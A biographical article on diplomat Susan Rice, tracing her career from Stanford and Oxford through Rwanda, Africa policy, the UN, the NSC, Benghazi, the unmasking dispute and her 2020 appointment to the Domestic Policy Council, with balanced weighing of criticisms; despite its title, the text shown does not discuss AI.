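# Susan Rice: Her Career in Foreign and Domestic Policy and Her Public Views on AI

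## Stanford, Oxford, the Clinton administration and Brookings, 1982–2008

Susan Elizabeth Rice (born 1964) is an American diplomat and policy adviser who served Presidents Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden. She began on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign, defense and intelligence policy for the president, and was assistant secretary of state for African affairs from 1997 to 2001. In 2009 Obama made her ambassador to the United Nations, where she represented the United States on the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorize force. In 2013 she became National Security Advisor, a post that needs no Senate confirmation, running the NSC staff and chairing meetings of cabinet-level security officials. Under Biden she directed the Domestic Policy Council (DPC), which coordinates policy on issues such as health, education, immigration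 and policing. She is the only person to have held both White House posts. She is not related to Condoleezza Rice, who was National Security Advisor under George W. Bush.

Rice called public service "the family business" at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Distinguished Voices Series with Susan E. Rice* in 2019. Her father became a governor of the Federal Reserve, and her mother helped create the Pell Grant, the federal subsidy for students from low-income families. Madeleine Albright, later secretary of state, was a family friend who would twice help her get a job. Rice entered Stanford in 1982 and graduated with honors in history in 1986. She then went to New College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship, where she earned an MPhil in 1988 and a DPhil in 1990, both in international relations.

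### The Oxford thesis

Her doctoral thesis, on the Commonwealth initiative in Zimbabwe in 1979–1980, won a prize from Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, as the most distinguished British dissertation in its field. Rhodesia's white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to forestall majority rule, and by 1979 it was at war with two guerrilla armies, one tied to Robert Mugabe's party and the other to Joshua Nkomo's. At Lancaster House in London that autumn, British diplomats brokered a ceasefire and a plan for elections. A Commonwealth Monitoring Force, mostly British with contingents from Kenya, Fiji, New Zealand and Australia, watched over the truce from late December until March. The guerrillas had one week to gather in designated camps. The monitors were spread across the country in some 110 small groups and were far too few to force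 either side to comply.

Blessing-Miles Tendi, in *Soldiers contra Diplomats* (2015), calls Rice's work the principal study of this ceasefire. Rice attributed its success partly to "easy relations" between the force's commanders and the British authorities, and she stressed that private talks with each side had helped the negotiations progress. Her account suggests that a monitoring force does well when its soldiers and the political authority above them work toward the same goals.

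Tendi thinks they did not. Using interviews and the private papers of the British commander, John Acland, he found that soldiers and diplomats disagreed about the timetable, the likely winner of the election and the date of withdrawal. Promises were also made in the private talks that the monitors didn't know about. One guerrilla commander believed that the Foreign Office had agreed to extend the assembly week if his men were late. When the week ended, the Rhodesian general claimed the right to attack the stragglers, and Acland had to persuade the British governor to give them more time. No researcher had used Acland's papers before, so Rice could hardly have known most of this in 1990, but it weakens one of the reasons she gave for the operation's success.

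Rice worked as a foreign policy aide on Michael Dukakis's 1988 presidential campaign. After Oxford, she spent about two years as a consultant at McKinsey & Company in Toronto.

### Rwanda, 1994

Rice joined the NSC staff in 1993, with Albright's help, as director for international organizations and peacekeeping. She worked for Richard Clarke, who was overseeing a review of the conditions under which Washington would support UN missions. Congress wanted to cut the cost of these missions. In late September 1993, according to documents described by the History News Network, Clarke hinted that the NSC might use Rwanda to prove that the United States could refuse a mission. Days later, eighteen American soldiers died in a raid in Mogadishu, and opposition to UN missions hardened further. The UN still sent a small force, UNAMIR, to Rwanda.

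The genocide began in April 1994. In about a hundred days, Hutu soldiers and militias killed some 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. Samantha Power, then a journalist and later Rice's colleague under Obama, reconstructed the American response in The Atlantic Monthly (2001). On April 15 the State Department instructed Albright, then UN ambassador, to demand the withdrawal of the whole UN force, UNAMIR. Albright disliked the instruction and appealed to the NSC, but Clarke and Rice would not change it. After several African governments also objected, Washington settled for a deep cut, and on April 21 the Security Council voted to reduce UNAMIR to 270 men. Its commander, Roméo Dallaire, kept 503. About 25,000 Rwandans had gathered at positions his troops held, and the killers generally avoided massacring large groups in front of foreigners, which suggests that a larger force might have protected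 many more people.

In Power's account, the Belgians, who had lost ten soldiers, asked Washington to give them cover for leaving. Drawing on White House papers released in 2015, Colum Lynch of Foreign Policy concluded in *Genocide Under Our Watch* (2015) that the White House had argued for a pullout before Belgium did. On April 9, Clarke had proposed ending the mission, and Lynch put him and Rice at the forefront of the effort to limit the UN operation. Rice was 29 and a subordinate, but people at her level had unusual influence because neither Clinton nor his National Security Advisor, Anthony Lake, ever called the senior officials together over Rwanda.

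Her handwritten notes from a meeting on April 21 include the question "How do we protect people if forces are withdrawn?" The National Security Archive's *22 Years Later US Still Classifying Bombshell Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (2016) treats the question as hers and calls the notes prescient. That may be right, but she could just as well have been recording someone else's worry. The Council voted for the cut that same day.

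The best-known charge against her concerns a teleconference between government agencies in late April. Officials were avoiding the word "genocide", partly because they feared it would oblige them to act under the Genocide Convention. By Power's account, Rice asked, if they used the word and then seemed to do nothing, "what will be the effect on the November [congressional] election". Tony Marley, a lieutenant colonel working at the State Department, remembered his colleagues' disbelief that anyone would say this aloud. Rice told Power that she did not recall the incident, and added, "If I said it, it was completely inappropriate, as well as irrelevant." The Washington Examiner's *Susan Rice’s aversion to US intervention against 1994 Rwandan genocide*, written when Biden was considering her as a running mate, states that she has since denied the remark outright, and biographies cite her 2019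 memoir for the same denial. The evidence against her is what participants remembered some years later, and Marley is the only one Power names. Power said in 2012 that she saw a gulf between what her sources had told her and the woman she had come to know, though by then the two were close.

Rice has also described the lesson of Rwanda in different ways. In 2001 she spoke of a "huge disconnect" between the logic of each decision and the moral consequences of all of them together, and said she had sworn that in another such crisis she would "come down on the side of dramatic action". In 2012, in The New Republic's *Susan Rice Isn’t Going Quietly*, she called it "garbage" to suggest that she was haunted by Rwanda or that it had driven every policy she had pursued since, including, by implication, her support for the 2011 intervention in Libya. She said the chief mistake was that nobody had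 even debated intervening, and that the right answer after a debate might still have been no. She admitted failure in both accounts, but in the first she committed herself to acting in a similar crisis, and in the second only to considering it.

### Africa policy, 1995–2001

In 1995 Rice became the NSC's senior director for African affairs. She had been wary of specializing in Africa. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2019), she recalled fearing that a mostly white security establishment would think a black woman working on Africa was unsuited to anything else. Two years later Albright, then secretary of state, urged Clinton to appoint Rice assistant secretary for Africa. At 32, Rice was the youngest person to have run one of the department's regional bureaus, and older officials, most of them men, thought her inexperienced. Richard Holbrooke, who became UN ambassador in 1999, was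 the most prominent of them, and Rice thought he was meddling in her territory.

The main economic achievement of the period was the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 2000. It lets eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa sell thousands of products, including clothing, duty-free in the United States. The president decides each year which countries qualify, based on criteria that include a market-based economy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. Countries that fail to meet them can lose their access, which gave Washington some leverage. Rice also helped to start a small program that trained selected African armies to respond to a future genocide.

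Much of her diplomacy depended on four former rebel leaders whom she and others in the administration praised as a "new generation": Isaias Afewerki in Eritrea, Meles Zenawi in Ethiopia, Paul Kagame in Rwanda and Yoweri Museveni in Uganda. Common Dreams (2013) quotes the Eritrean-American journalist Salem Solomon as saying that "her optimism was misplaced". John Prendergast, who worked on Africa policy with Rice, answered that most of these men had only recently taken power, that they grew more authoritarian later, and that both parties in Washington praised them as reformers into the mid-2000s.

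In May 1998 Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war over their border. Rice spent much of the next two years working on the peace talks alongside Lake, who had left the White House and returned as Clinton's envoy, and Gayle Smith of the NSC. The Algiers Agreement of December 2000 ended the fighting, and the White House gave all three an award for their part in it. The agreement left the border to an independent commission, whose ruling Ethiopia refused for years to carry out. The two governments did not make full peace until 2018.

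The most serious criticism of Rice concerns Congo. Jason Stearns, who has written a history of the Congo wars, made it in *Foreign Policy* when Obama was considering her for secretary of state. In *Rwandan Ghosts*, Stearns (2012) called the matter far more serious than the Benghazi affair then in the news. In 1996 Rwanda invaded its neighbor, then called Zaire, to break up refugee camps where the perpetrators of the genocide were regrouping. Its troops also killed thousands of Hutu civilians. Together with Congolese rebels, they then overthrew the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko. In 1998 Rwanda backed a second rebellion, against the man it had helped to install. The war that followed probably killed millions, mostly through hunger and disease. Washington withheld aid from Congo's new government over the massacres of refugees but imposed no sanction on Rwanda. An official from the administration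 told Stearns that it had "not once" formally condemned Rwanda's conduct in eastern Congo.

In the most damaging story about Rice, she returned from Central Africa and said that Museveni and Kagame knew how to prevent another genocide, so all the United States had to do was "look the other way". Stearns credits the story to the French scholar Gérard Prunier and says that Howard French of The New York Times confirmed it. But Prunier has been cited as attributing the words to a member of her staff, while French's sources attributed them to Rice herself. Both accounts are second-hand. On the record, however, Rice told Congress weeks into the 1998 war that the United States had "in no way supported, encouraged, or condoned" the intervention, and called the charge "specious and ridiculous". She had also criticized Rwanda's repression at home. Stearns's stronger argument, which does not depend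 on the anecdote, is that the United States was giving Rwanda substantial aid and could have used it as pressure. The only excuse Howard Wolpe, the U.S. envoy to the region, could offer was that officials had not known what to make of the reports of abuses.

In Sierra Leone, Rice was criticized for supporting the Lomé accord of July 1999, which gave an amnesty to the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army notorious for cutting off civilians' limbs, and brought its leader, Foday Sankoh, into the government. The accord collapsed within a year. Rice says that the United States opposed the amnesty. Smith defended the accord as a way to stop the violence and gain "some breathing space", and pointed out that the country was at peace by 2012. But that peace came after British and UN troops had confronted the rebels, so it is little evidence that the accord was a good one.

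The allegation about Sudan has the least evidence behind it. Timothy Carney, a former US ambassador there, claimed in a 2002 article he co-wrote that Sudan had offered in 1997 to share its intelligence on Osama bin Laden, who had lived in the country until 1996, and that Rice and Clarke had successfully lobbied to keep American officials from dealing with its government. The 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence for a related claim, that Sudan had offered to hand over bin Laden himself. Rice's own memoir is usually cited for the statement that neither the commission nor an earlier congressional inquiry found evidence that Sudan had offered to share its intelligence.

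### Brookings and the Iraq war

When Clinton left office in 2001, Rice became a managing director of Intellibridge, a consulting firm. The Washington Examiner reports that she also consulted for the Rwandan government in the early Bush years, but she has repeatedly denied any improper relationship with Kagame. In 2002 she moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as a senior fellow.

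Her work there focused on the danger that poor and badly governed countries pose to rich ones. She argued that poverty makes civil war more likely and leaves governments unable to police their territory or detect an epidemic early, so terrorists, traffickers and diseases cross borders. She therefore saw development aid as a matter of American security as well as conscience. In 2008 she and Stewart Patrick published an index that ranked 141 developing countries by their economic, political, security and social performance, with Somalia the weakest. But many very weak states do little harm to anyone except their neighbors, while some stronger ones shelter terrorists by choice. Patrick concluded in a 2011 book that the link between state weakness and threats to other countries was much less regular than policymakers had assumed.

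Rice's position on Iraq was less clear than she later suggested. In her memoir she calls herself one of the very few Brookings scholars "to openly oppose the Iraq War", which she saw as a diversion from the fight against al-Qaeda. Two colleagues from that time, Michael O'Hanlon and Ivo Daalder, also remembered her as a consistent opponent. In 2012 the columnist Peter Beinart reviewed her National Public Radio interviews from late 2002 and early 2003 and judged her position equivocal. In December 2002 she said "It's clear that Iraq poses a major threat" and spoke of the need to deal forcefully with its weapons, while demanding that the Bush administration be more honest about the costs of the war and of rebuilding afterwards. Her colleagues may well be right about what she thought, but the interviews don't support her claim to have opposed the war openly, because in them she questioned the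 preparation and the costs more than the decision to fight.

Rice had advised John Kerry in 2004 and did not want to work again for a candidate who had voted to authorize the Iraq war. That ruled out Hillary Clinton, whom most of Rice's peers were backing for 2008, and Rice became one of the first prominent foreign policy figures to join Obama. She took leave from Brookings for the campaign but kept her fellowship until she went to the UN in January 2009, which is probably why some accounts end her time at Brookings in 2008 and others in 2009.

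## UN ambassador and National Security Advisor, 2009–2017

The Senate confirmed Rice by voice vote on January 22, 2009, and she became the first black woman to represent the United States at the UN. She negotiated in New York with the other members of the Security Council. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Susan Rice* (2017), she recalled spending more hours with the Russian ambassador "than with my husband". Obama restored cabinet rank to the post, so she also had a vote in Washington on the Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials debate national security policy.

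### Sanctions on North Korea and Iran

North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on May 25, 2009. Resolution 1874, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on June 12, banned the country from exporting weapons and from importing any except small arms. It called on governments to inspect suspicious cargo and forbade them to refuel suspect ships. A flag state that refused an inspection at sea had to direct the ship to a port to be inspected. But the resolution did not authorize boarding ships by force, so enforcement depended on governments that were often reluctant, especially China. North Korea tested another nuclear device in February 2013.

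Agreement on Iran was harder to reach. Resolution 1929, of June 9, 2010, banned the sale of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles to Iran, prohibited work on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, and froze the assets of forty companies and organizations. Twelve members voted for it and Lebanon abstained. Brazil and Turkey voted against it because three weeks earlier they had persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States objected that Iran would keep enough uranium for a bomb and go on enriching. The resolution did not stop the enrichment, but the European Union and the United States used it as the basis for much harsher measures against Iran's banks and oil exports, which probably did more to bring Iran to serious talks.

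### Libya, Syria and Congo

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi, the center of the revolt against him. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, National Security Advisor Thomas Donilon and the counterterrorism adviser John Brennan opposed American intervention. Rice and Samantha Power, by then on the NSC staff, favored it, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton came to support it. Rice had scorned the first British and French proposal, for a no-fly zone. The French ambassador, Gérard Araud, remembered her telling him that he would not drag the United States into "your shitty war". Obama also doubted that a no-fly zone would stop tanks, and Rice returned to the Security Council with a much broader draft resolution.

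Resolution 1973 passed on March 17 with ten votes in favor. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution authorized a no-fly zone and "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of an occupation force. Air strikes led by France, Britain and the United States halted the advance on Benghazi. NATO took command at the end of March, and the bombing continued until rebels caught and killed Gaddafi in October. Libya later fell back into civil war, and Obama called the failure to plan for the aftermath the worst mistake of his presidency.

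At a closed Council meeting in April 2011, Rice reportedly told the other ambassadors that Gaddafi's troops were using rape to terrorize civilians and that their commanders had issued them Viagra. Nobody has substantiated this claim. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Doctors Without Borders found no first-hand evidence of mass rape. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that rapes had occurred, but it could not establish a widespread campaign or an official policy. The claim may contain some truth, since victims in Libya had strong reasons to stay silent, but Rice presented it as fact during a war she had helped to authorize.

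Russia and China vetoed three resolutions on Syria while Rice was ambassador. The first, in October 2011, condemned the government's repression and raised the possibility of sanctions. It won nine votes. The second, in February 2012, supported an Arab League plan for President Bashar al-Assad to hand power to his deputy. It won thirteen votes and included no sanctions or authority to use force. Rice said the United States was "disgusted" by the veto. The third, in July, threatened sanctions if the army kept heavy weapons in the cities, and won eleven votes. Russian diplomats said they would not allow a repeat of Libya, where a mandate to protect civilians had turned into the removal of a government. Russia might well have vetoed the drafts anyway, because Syria was an ally, bought its arms and hosted its naval base, but the Libyan campaign had given it an argument that other governments took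 seriously.

In 2012, critics again complained that Rice was too lenient toward Rwanda. UN experts had found that Rwanda was arming and directing M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo notorious for atrocities. Human rights activists accused Rice of delaying the experts' findings and keeping Rwanda's name out of Council statements. By one diplomat's account, when Araud urged her to name Rwanda, she replied that without M23 some other group would be doing the same thing. The administration argued that public blame would hinder regional talks, and it suspended only a token amount of military aid. M23 captured the city of Goma that November. It collapsed a year later, after several donors had cut aid to Rwanda and the UN had sent a combat brigade, which suggests that the critics were right about the value of pressure.

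### Benghazi and the lost nomination

On September 11, 2012, militants attacked the American diplomatic compound in Benghazi and then a nearby CIA annex. They killed Ambassador J. Christopher Stevens, the information officer Sean Smith, and two former Navy SEALs, Glen Doherty and Tyrone Woods. Hours earlier, a crowd angry about an anti-Muslim video made in the United States had broken into the embassy grounds in Cairo.

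The House Intelligence Committee asked the CIA for talking points that its members could use in public. All eleven drafts described the attack as spontaneously inspired by the protest in Cairo. Early drafts also mentioned Ansar al-Sharia, a local Islamist militia, and earlier CIA warnings about threats in the city. CIA officials removed both after the State Department objected. The talking points did not mention the video, but Rice also received a memo from Ben Rhodes, a deputy National Security Advisor. One goal in the memo for her interviews was to show that the region's protests came from the video and not from "a broader failure of policy".

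On September 16, seven weeks before the presidential election, Rice appeared on five Sunday television programs. She said that, based on the best information so far, a spontaneous protest over the video had begun in Benghazi and extremists with heavy weapons had then joined it. On CBS, just after the head of Libya's parliament called the attack planned, Rice said the government had no information leading it to that conclusion.

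In a letter of November 19, 97 House Republicans called Rice's statements "misleading" and told Obama not to choose her to succeed Clinton. The House does not vote on nominations, but several Republican senators were also hostile. John McCain, Lindsey Graham and Kelly Ayotte said they were more troubled after meeting with Rice. Susan Collins, who had enthusiastically endorsed Rice at her 2009 confirmation hearing, would not commit to supporting her. On December 13, Rice asked Obama to drop her from consideration because she expected a long and disruptive confirmation fight. Obama then nominated John Kerry.

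Congress investigated Benghazi ten times, including six investigations by Republican-controlled House committees, and none concluded that Rice had deliberately misled the public. The fullest account of the intelligence is *Investigative Report on the Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Facilities in Benghazi, Libya*, which took nearly two years. Rogers and Ruppersberger (2014), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that "there was no protest," in a passage WGBH (2014) quoted at length. But the CIA did not change its assessment until September 24, eight days after Rice spoke. By then it had security-camera footage from the compound, and the FBI had begun to circulate interviews with Americans who had been there. The report called the process behind the talking points "flawed" and the administration's first public account not fully accurate. Even the Daily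 Signal, a conservative outlet, reported that the committee had found no cover-up and no deliberate misconduct (Siegel, 2014).

The committee counted 21 intelligence reports of a protest. Fourteen of them came from an office that monitors foreign news, so much of this evidence was press reporting. But on September 15 the CIA's station chief in Tripoli told his headquarters that the attack had not grown out of a protest, though nothing shows that Rice saw his message.

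A later House select committee split along party lines in 2016. The Democrats headed one section of their report "No Intentionally Misleading Public Statements". The Republican majority published emails in which a State Department officer who worked on Libya told colleagues that Rice had gone "off the reservation". They also argued, fairly, that she had tied the attack to the video more firmly than the talking points did. But she repeated what the CIA believed at the time about the protest, and the evidence that she acted in bad faith is weak.

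### Running the NSC

Rice succeeded Donilon as National Security Advisor on July 1, 2013. She told the House Intelligence Committee that she read 20 to 30 pieces of intelligence on an average day, six days a week. Her main task was to turn departments' differing positions into choices for the president. Working groups drafted options, a committee of deputies tested them, and the principals, chaired by Rice, sent Obama their recommendations.

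Rice's testimony about Russia's interference in the 2016 election shows how this worked in a crisis. She first learned from press reports in June that hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee. From early August, she limited the discussion to principals, without their aides, and only three to five of her own staff. Her deputy Avril Haines oversaw the work on economic and diplomatic penalties, while Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, handled cyber options. Obama warned Vladimir Putin in person in early September, and the administration publicly blamed Russia on October 7.

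The penalties were ready by September, but Rice and her colleagues held them back until after the election. They feared that punishing Russia earlier would look partisan and provoke the attacks on voting systems that they were trying to prevent. In December Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies. The Treasury had advised against stronger economic sanctions because they could also damage the European and American financial systems. Rice reluctantly agreed at the time but told the committee that she now had "some misgivings". She defended the warnings as effective, since she had seen no falsified documents or vote tampering. But the warnings had not stopped the leaks, as WikiLeaks began to publish emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman on the day the administration publicly blamed Russia.

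The most common complaint about the NSC in these years was that it did too much itself. Its staff had grown to about 400 people. Rice began to cut it, but in 2016 Congress still capped policy staff at 200. Chuck Hagel, defense secretary until early 2015, complained that long meetings ended without decisions and that the White House interfered in his department's business. In 2014 he sent Rice a memo criticizing the lack of a clear policy toward Assad.

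Three Security Council diplomats called Rice's negotiating style rude, though others saw sexism in that criticism. When she dismissed a Russian demand for an inquiry into NATO's bombing of Libya as a "cheap stunt", Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, asked her to replace her "Stanford dictionary of expletives" with something more Victorian. Dennis Ross, who advised Obama on the Middle East, blamed her "combative mind-set" for worsening relations with Israel and compared her unfavorably with Donilon. David Rothkopf of Foreign Policy agreed that Rice could be hard to work with, but likened her toughness to that of James Baker and Henry Kissinger and thought her closeness to Obama made her effective.

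### From Syria to the Israel aid agreement

On August 21, 2013, weeks after Rice became National Security Advisor, Assad's forces killed hundreds of civilians near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line a year earlier. He was close to ordering air strikes when he told his advisers that he would first ask Congress for authorization. Only Rice objected, arguing that Congress would refuse and that he should order the strikes without its approval. Support in Congress proved so weak that neither chamber held a full vote.

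Russia then offered an alternative to air strikes, and Rice and Kerry pursued it. That September, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons. International teams removed 1,300 metric tons, far more than air strikes could have destroyed. In January 2017, Rice said on National Public Radio that Syria had given up its stockpile "verifiably". Less than three months later, a sarin attack by Assad's air force killed more than eighty people, which showed that the government had either kept some of the gas or made more.

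Rice also took a harder line than Kerry on Egypt. After security forces killed more than 800 protesters in Cairo in August 2013, she led a review that ended with the suspension of some arms deliveries.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 was the kind of threat Rice had written about at Brookings. She helped coordinate the American response, which included sending nearly 3,000 troops to Liberia to build treatment centers and move supplies. Obama resisted calls to ban travelers from the affected countries, arguing that a ban would lead travelers to hide their movements and discourage health workers from going. More than 11,000 people died in West Africa, but the epidemic did not spread widely elsewhere. Rice's staff afterward set up an NSC office for global health security, which the Trump administration dissolved in 2018.

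Kerry led the negotiations that produced the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, while Rice coordinated policy in Washington. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years and to cut its working centrifuges by about half. In return it got relief from sanctions, including those Rice had negotiated in Resolution 1929. Critics objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did little to restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

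Rice's staff negotiated with Cuba themselves. Rhodes and Ricardo Zúñiga, an NSC director, held secret talks with Cuban officials for eighteen months before Obama announced in December 2014 that the two countries would restore diplomatic relations. The talks were effective, but they were also an example of the centralization that cabinet secretaries complained about.

Rice presented the 2015 National Security Strategy at Brookings that February. It set out Obama's priorities for his last two years in office. She called its agenda "ambitious yet achievable" and said that the country faced numerous dangers, but none that threatened its existence as the Second World War and the Cold War had. The strategy ranked climate change and epidemics alongside terrorism and nuclear weapons, and Obama's introduction called for "strategic patience". Graham mocked that phrase and doubted it would intimidate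 Putin or the Islamic State.

Despite the friction Ross described, Rice negotiated the largest military aid package in Israel's history. The September 2016 agreement promised $38 billion over ten years, including $5 billion for missile defense. Israel had to phase out its right to spend about a quarter of the aid on its own defense industry, and it agreed not to lobby Congress for more except in an emergency. Graham objected to the lobbying condition because it limited what Congress could give. Three months later the administration abstained on a Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements, although Rice had vetoed a similar one in 2011.

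### The unmasking dispute

When American agencies spy on foreigners, they also pick up information about Americans who talk to those foreigners or come up in their conversations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, usually replaces an American's name in its reports with a label such as "U.S. person 1". An official who reads the report can ask for the name if it is necessary to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. The federal prosecutor John Bash reviewed the practice for the Justice Department and noted in *Requests for U.S. Person Identities in Intelligence Reports* (2020) that senior officials can meet this standard fairly easily.

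On April 3, 2017, the columnist Eli Lake reported in Bloomberg View that Rice had requested the names of Trump associates. IBTimes UK repeated his account that she had done so many times and that White House lawyers had found the requests during a review. Talking Points Memo pointed out that Lake had also called the requests "likely within the law". Trump nevertheless accused her of a crime. Rice called the charge that she had used intelligence for political spying "absolutely false", according to MPR News' *Obama aide denies using intel to spy on Trump advisers* (2017). Fortune (2017) reported that she would not say whether she had asked for the names, because the answer was classified.

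An earlier interview, in March, made her position harder to defend. Judy Woodruff of PBS had asked her about a claim by Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, that surveillance had caught Trump's associates and that officials might have disclosed their identities. Rice replied, "I know nothing about this." The Federalist (2017) treated this as a lie once her later testimony became known. Rice said she had not known which reports Nunes meant. That is possible, since he had not identified them, but her answer was misleading because she had requested such names herself.

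Rice testified under oath to the House Intelligence Committee in September 2017. She said that when she wanted a name from an intelligence report, she asked the officer who gave her the daily intelligence briefing. The agency behind the report decided whether to provide the name, and she received the answer orally within about three days. Agencies refused some requests. She might need a name to know, for instance, whether a person offering technology to a hostile government could supply it. She was also concerned about private individuals conducting their own foreign policy during the transition, when, as she put it, "we have one government at a time". She could not recall specific requests about Russia but thought she had probably made some. She denied any political motive and said she had never leaked a name.

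According to unnamed sources cited by CNN (2017), Rice made one of her requests to find out why Mohammed bin Zayed, the crown prince of the United Arab Emirates, had come to New York in December 2016. He had not told the Obama administration he was coming, although visiting leaders customarily do, and he spent three hours at Trump Tower with Michael Flynn, Jared Kushner and Steve Bannon, the Americans whose names she requested. Several Republicans who heard her testimony were satisfied. Tom Rooney said he had heard nothing to suggest she did anything illegal, and Mike Conaway, who had taken over the Russia investigation from Nunes, called her "a good witness".

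Attorney General William Barr ordered a further review in May 2020. Bash's team examined requests from March 2016 through January 2017 and interviewed twenty government employees who had briefed senior officials or handled requests for the briefings. Bash found no evidence of political or other improper motives and no basis for a criminal investigation. None of the requests before the election sought the name of an apparent Trump campaign associate. During the transition, briefers had made nearly all the relevant requests on their own initiative, to have the names ready if an official asked. Bash found only one that a senior official had made personally. He questioned whether that official, whom he did not name, had needed the identity, but saw no sign of a political purpose. Early reports that Rice made numerous requests about the transition are therefore hard to explain unless they included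 requests made by briefers.

The Justice Department kept the review secret until BuzzFeed News published it in 2022, after a lawsuit, in *Here’s The DOJ Report Finding That Obama Officials Didn’t Improperly Unmask Gen*. The review also undercut the theory that unmasking had led to the leak of Flynn's calls with the Russian ambassador, because the FBI had shared transcripts of those calls with his name already visible. Richard Grenell had released a list of officials cleared to receive Flynn's name in other reports, and Rice was not on it. He rejected Bash's account of the briefers, insisting in the Washington Examiner's *US attorney said Flynn’s name was not masked before leak* that the officials themselves "HAD to make the request". But the NSA's records and the people who prepared the briefings supported Bash.

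Bash was still "troubled" by how easily political appointees could learn the names of people working for an incoming president. A single request made in bad faith would be very hard to detect unless the official then leaked the name. He proposed a stricter standard for disclosing names connected with a campaign or transition, with central approval and separate records of such requests. He also wanted the next administration's intelligence director and attorney general to be notified of every name disclosed.

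## Memoir and the Domestic Policy Council, 2017–2023

After leaving the White House in January 2017, Rice took fellowships at American University and Harvard, joined the board of Netflix and wrote opinion pieces for The New York Times. In August 2017, as Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", she argued that the United States could, if necessary, tolerate the country's nuclear weapons and deter their use, as it had deterred the Soviet Union. Eight years earlier she had negotiated sanctions meant to prevent a nuclear-armed North Korea. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, she criticized Washington's closeness to Saudi Arabia, and she also criticized Trump's withdrawal of troops from northern Syria in 2019.

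Rice briefly considered running for the Senate in Maine. In October 2018 Maine senator Susan Collins, who had declined to commit to supporting Rice in 2012, announced that she would vote to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. When a former Obama aide asked on Twitter who wanted to run for the Senate there, Rice answered "Me". She told the Council on Foreign Relations that she had not been very serious at first, but then felt obliged to consider it properly. Her mother's family came from Maine, and she had a home there. She decided against running in April 2019, and later cited her daughter, who was still in high school.

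### "Tough Love"

Rice's memoir, *Tough Love: My Story of the Things Worth Fighting For*, came out in October 2019. It covers her family, whose ancestors include slaves in South Carolina and immigrants from Jamaica, her parents' divorce, and her career up to the handover to Trump. The book opens with workmen removing an Obama-era carpet with a Martin Luther King Jr. quotation woven into it, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Tough Love*. Rice settled on the title after dinner with a poet friend. It means "loving fiercely but not uncritically", she said in a lecture covered by The Brown Daily Herald's *Licht ’38 lecture features Susan Rice* (2019), and she applied the phrase to her parents, children, staff and country.

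Rice wrote the book partly to answer the accusations over Benghazi, which she had felt unable to do at length while she spoke for the president. Caitlyn Kim, in a review carried by KPBS as *Former U.N. Ambassador Susan Rice Aims To Reclaim Her Voice* (2019), found that she rebutted them point by point. Rice asked a former Fox News producer, who told her that every story needs a villain, why the network had singled her out. She also revealed that her mother had advised her not to do the Sunday programs.

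Rice is more critical of her record on Libya and Syria. She still thinks intervening in Libya was right, but says the United States and its allies did too little to help build a state after Gaddafi fell. She blames the administration's divisions over the war and, after Benghazi, Washington's declining willingness to stay involved. On Syria, she concludes she was "right on the politics but wrong on the policy" in urging Obama to strike without congressional approval, because the diplomacy that followed achieved more. She also says she was ready to resign only once, in 2014, if Obama had barred travelers from the West African countries with Ebola.

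Reviewers generally credited Rice with admitting mistakes but disagreed about how much she had explained. Abby D. Phillip, in a New York Times Book Review piece excerpted in Book Marks' *Abby D. Phillip*, called the policy chapters "clinical" and found no overarching narrative about foreign policy in them, but praised Rice for owning up to her reputation as a difficult boss. Another reviewer, excerpted in Book Marks' *Tough Love*, objected that Rice's refusal to write a "tell-all" keeps readers from learning what went wrong over Libya. The complaint is fair because Rice blames divided colleagues, and readers can't judge that without knowing who argued for what. The harshest reviewer disliked having to get through family anecdotes and platitudes to reach her self-defense.

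The book ends with an appeal to Americans to bridge their political divisions, for the sake of democracy at home and leadership abroad. Rice draws on loud arguments with her son, a conservative Republican, with whom she still talks. She was blunter while promoting the book at Stanford, where she said, "Our domestic political divisions are our greatest national security threat," according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Pragmatic progressive’* (2019). Her account of Syria offers some support for this. Partly because of her treatment over Benghazi, she had expected Republicans to refuse Obama's request to use force even if they agreed with it.

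### From the vice-presidential search to the DPC

Biden had promised to choose a woman as his running mate in 2020, and Rice reached his short list. She had worked closely with him when he was vice president, but she had never run for office, and Republicans would have revived their attacks on her over Benghazi. On August 11 he chose Kamala Harris. After the election he also considered Rice for secretary of state, a post for which she would have faced steep odds in the Senate, according to Axios' *Biden taps Susan Rice to steer domestic policy*. Biden chose Antony Blinken, once her deputy at the NSC, and on December 10 he named Rice director of the DPC, a job that did not require Senate confirmation.

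The Associated Press' *Biden taps Rice as domestic policy adviser, McDonough for VA* called her appointment a "surprising shift" because nearly all of her experience was in foreign policy. The new job gave her broad influence over immigration, health care and racial inequality. Biden's transition team stressed her knowledge of how to use the federal government. Axios interpreted the appointment as reflecting a wish to manage foreign, economic and domestic policy together, with Rice working alongside Jake Sullivan, the new National Security Advisor, and Brian Deese, the chief economic adviser. In *Biden's Susan Rice pick shows how domestic policy is becoming international* (Bray and Branley, 2020), two Atlantic Council experts argued that the time was right for someone with an international background.

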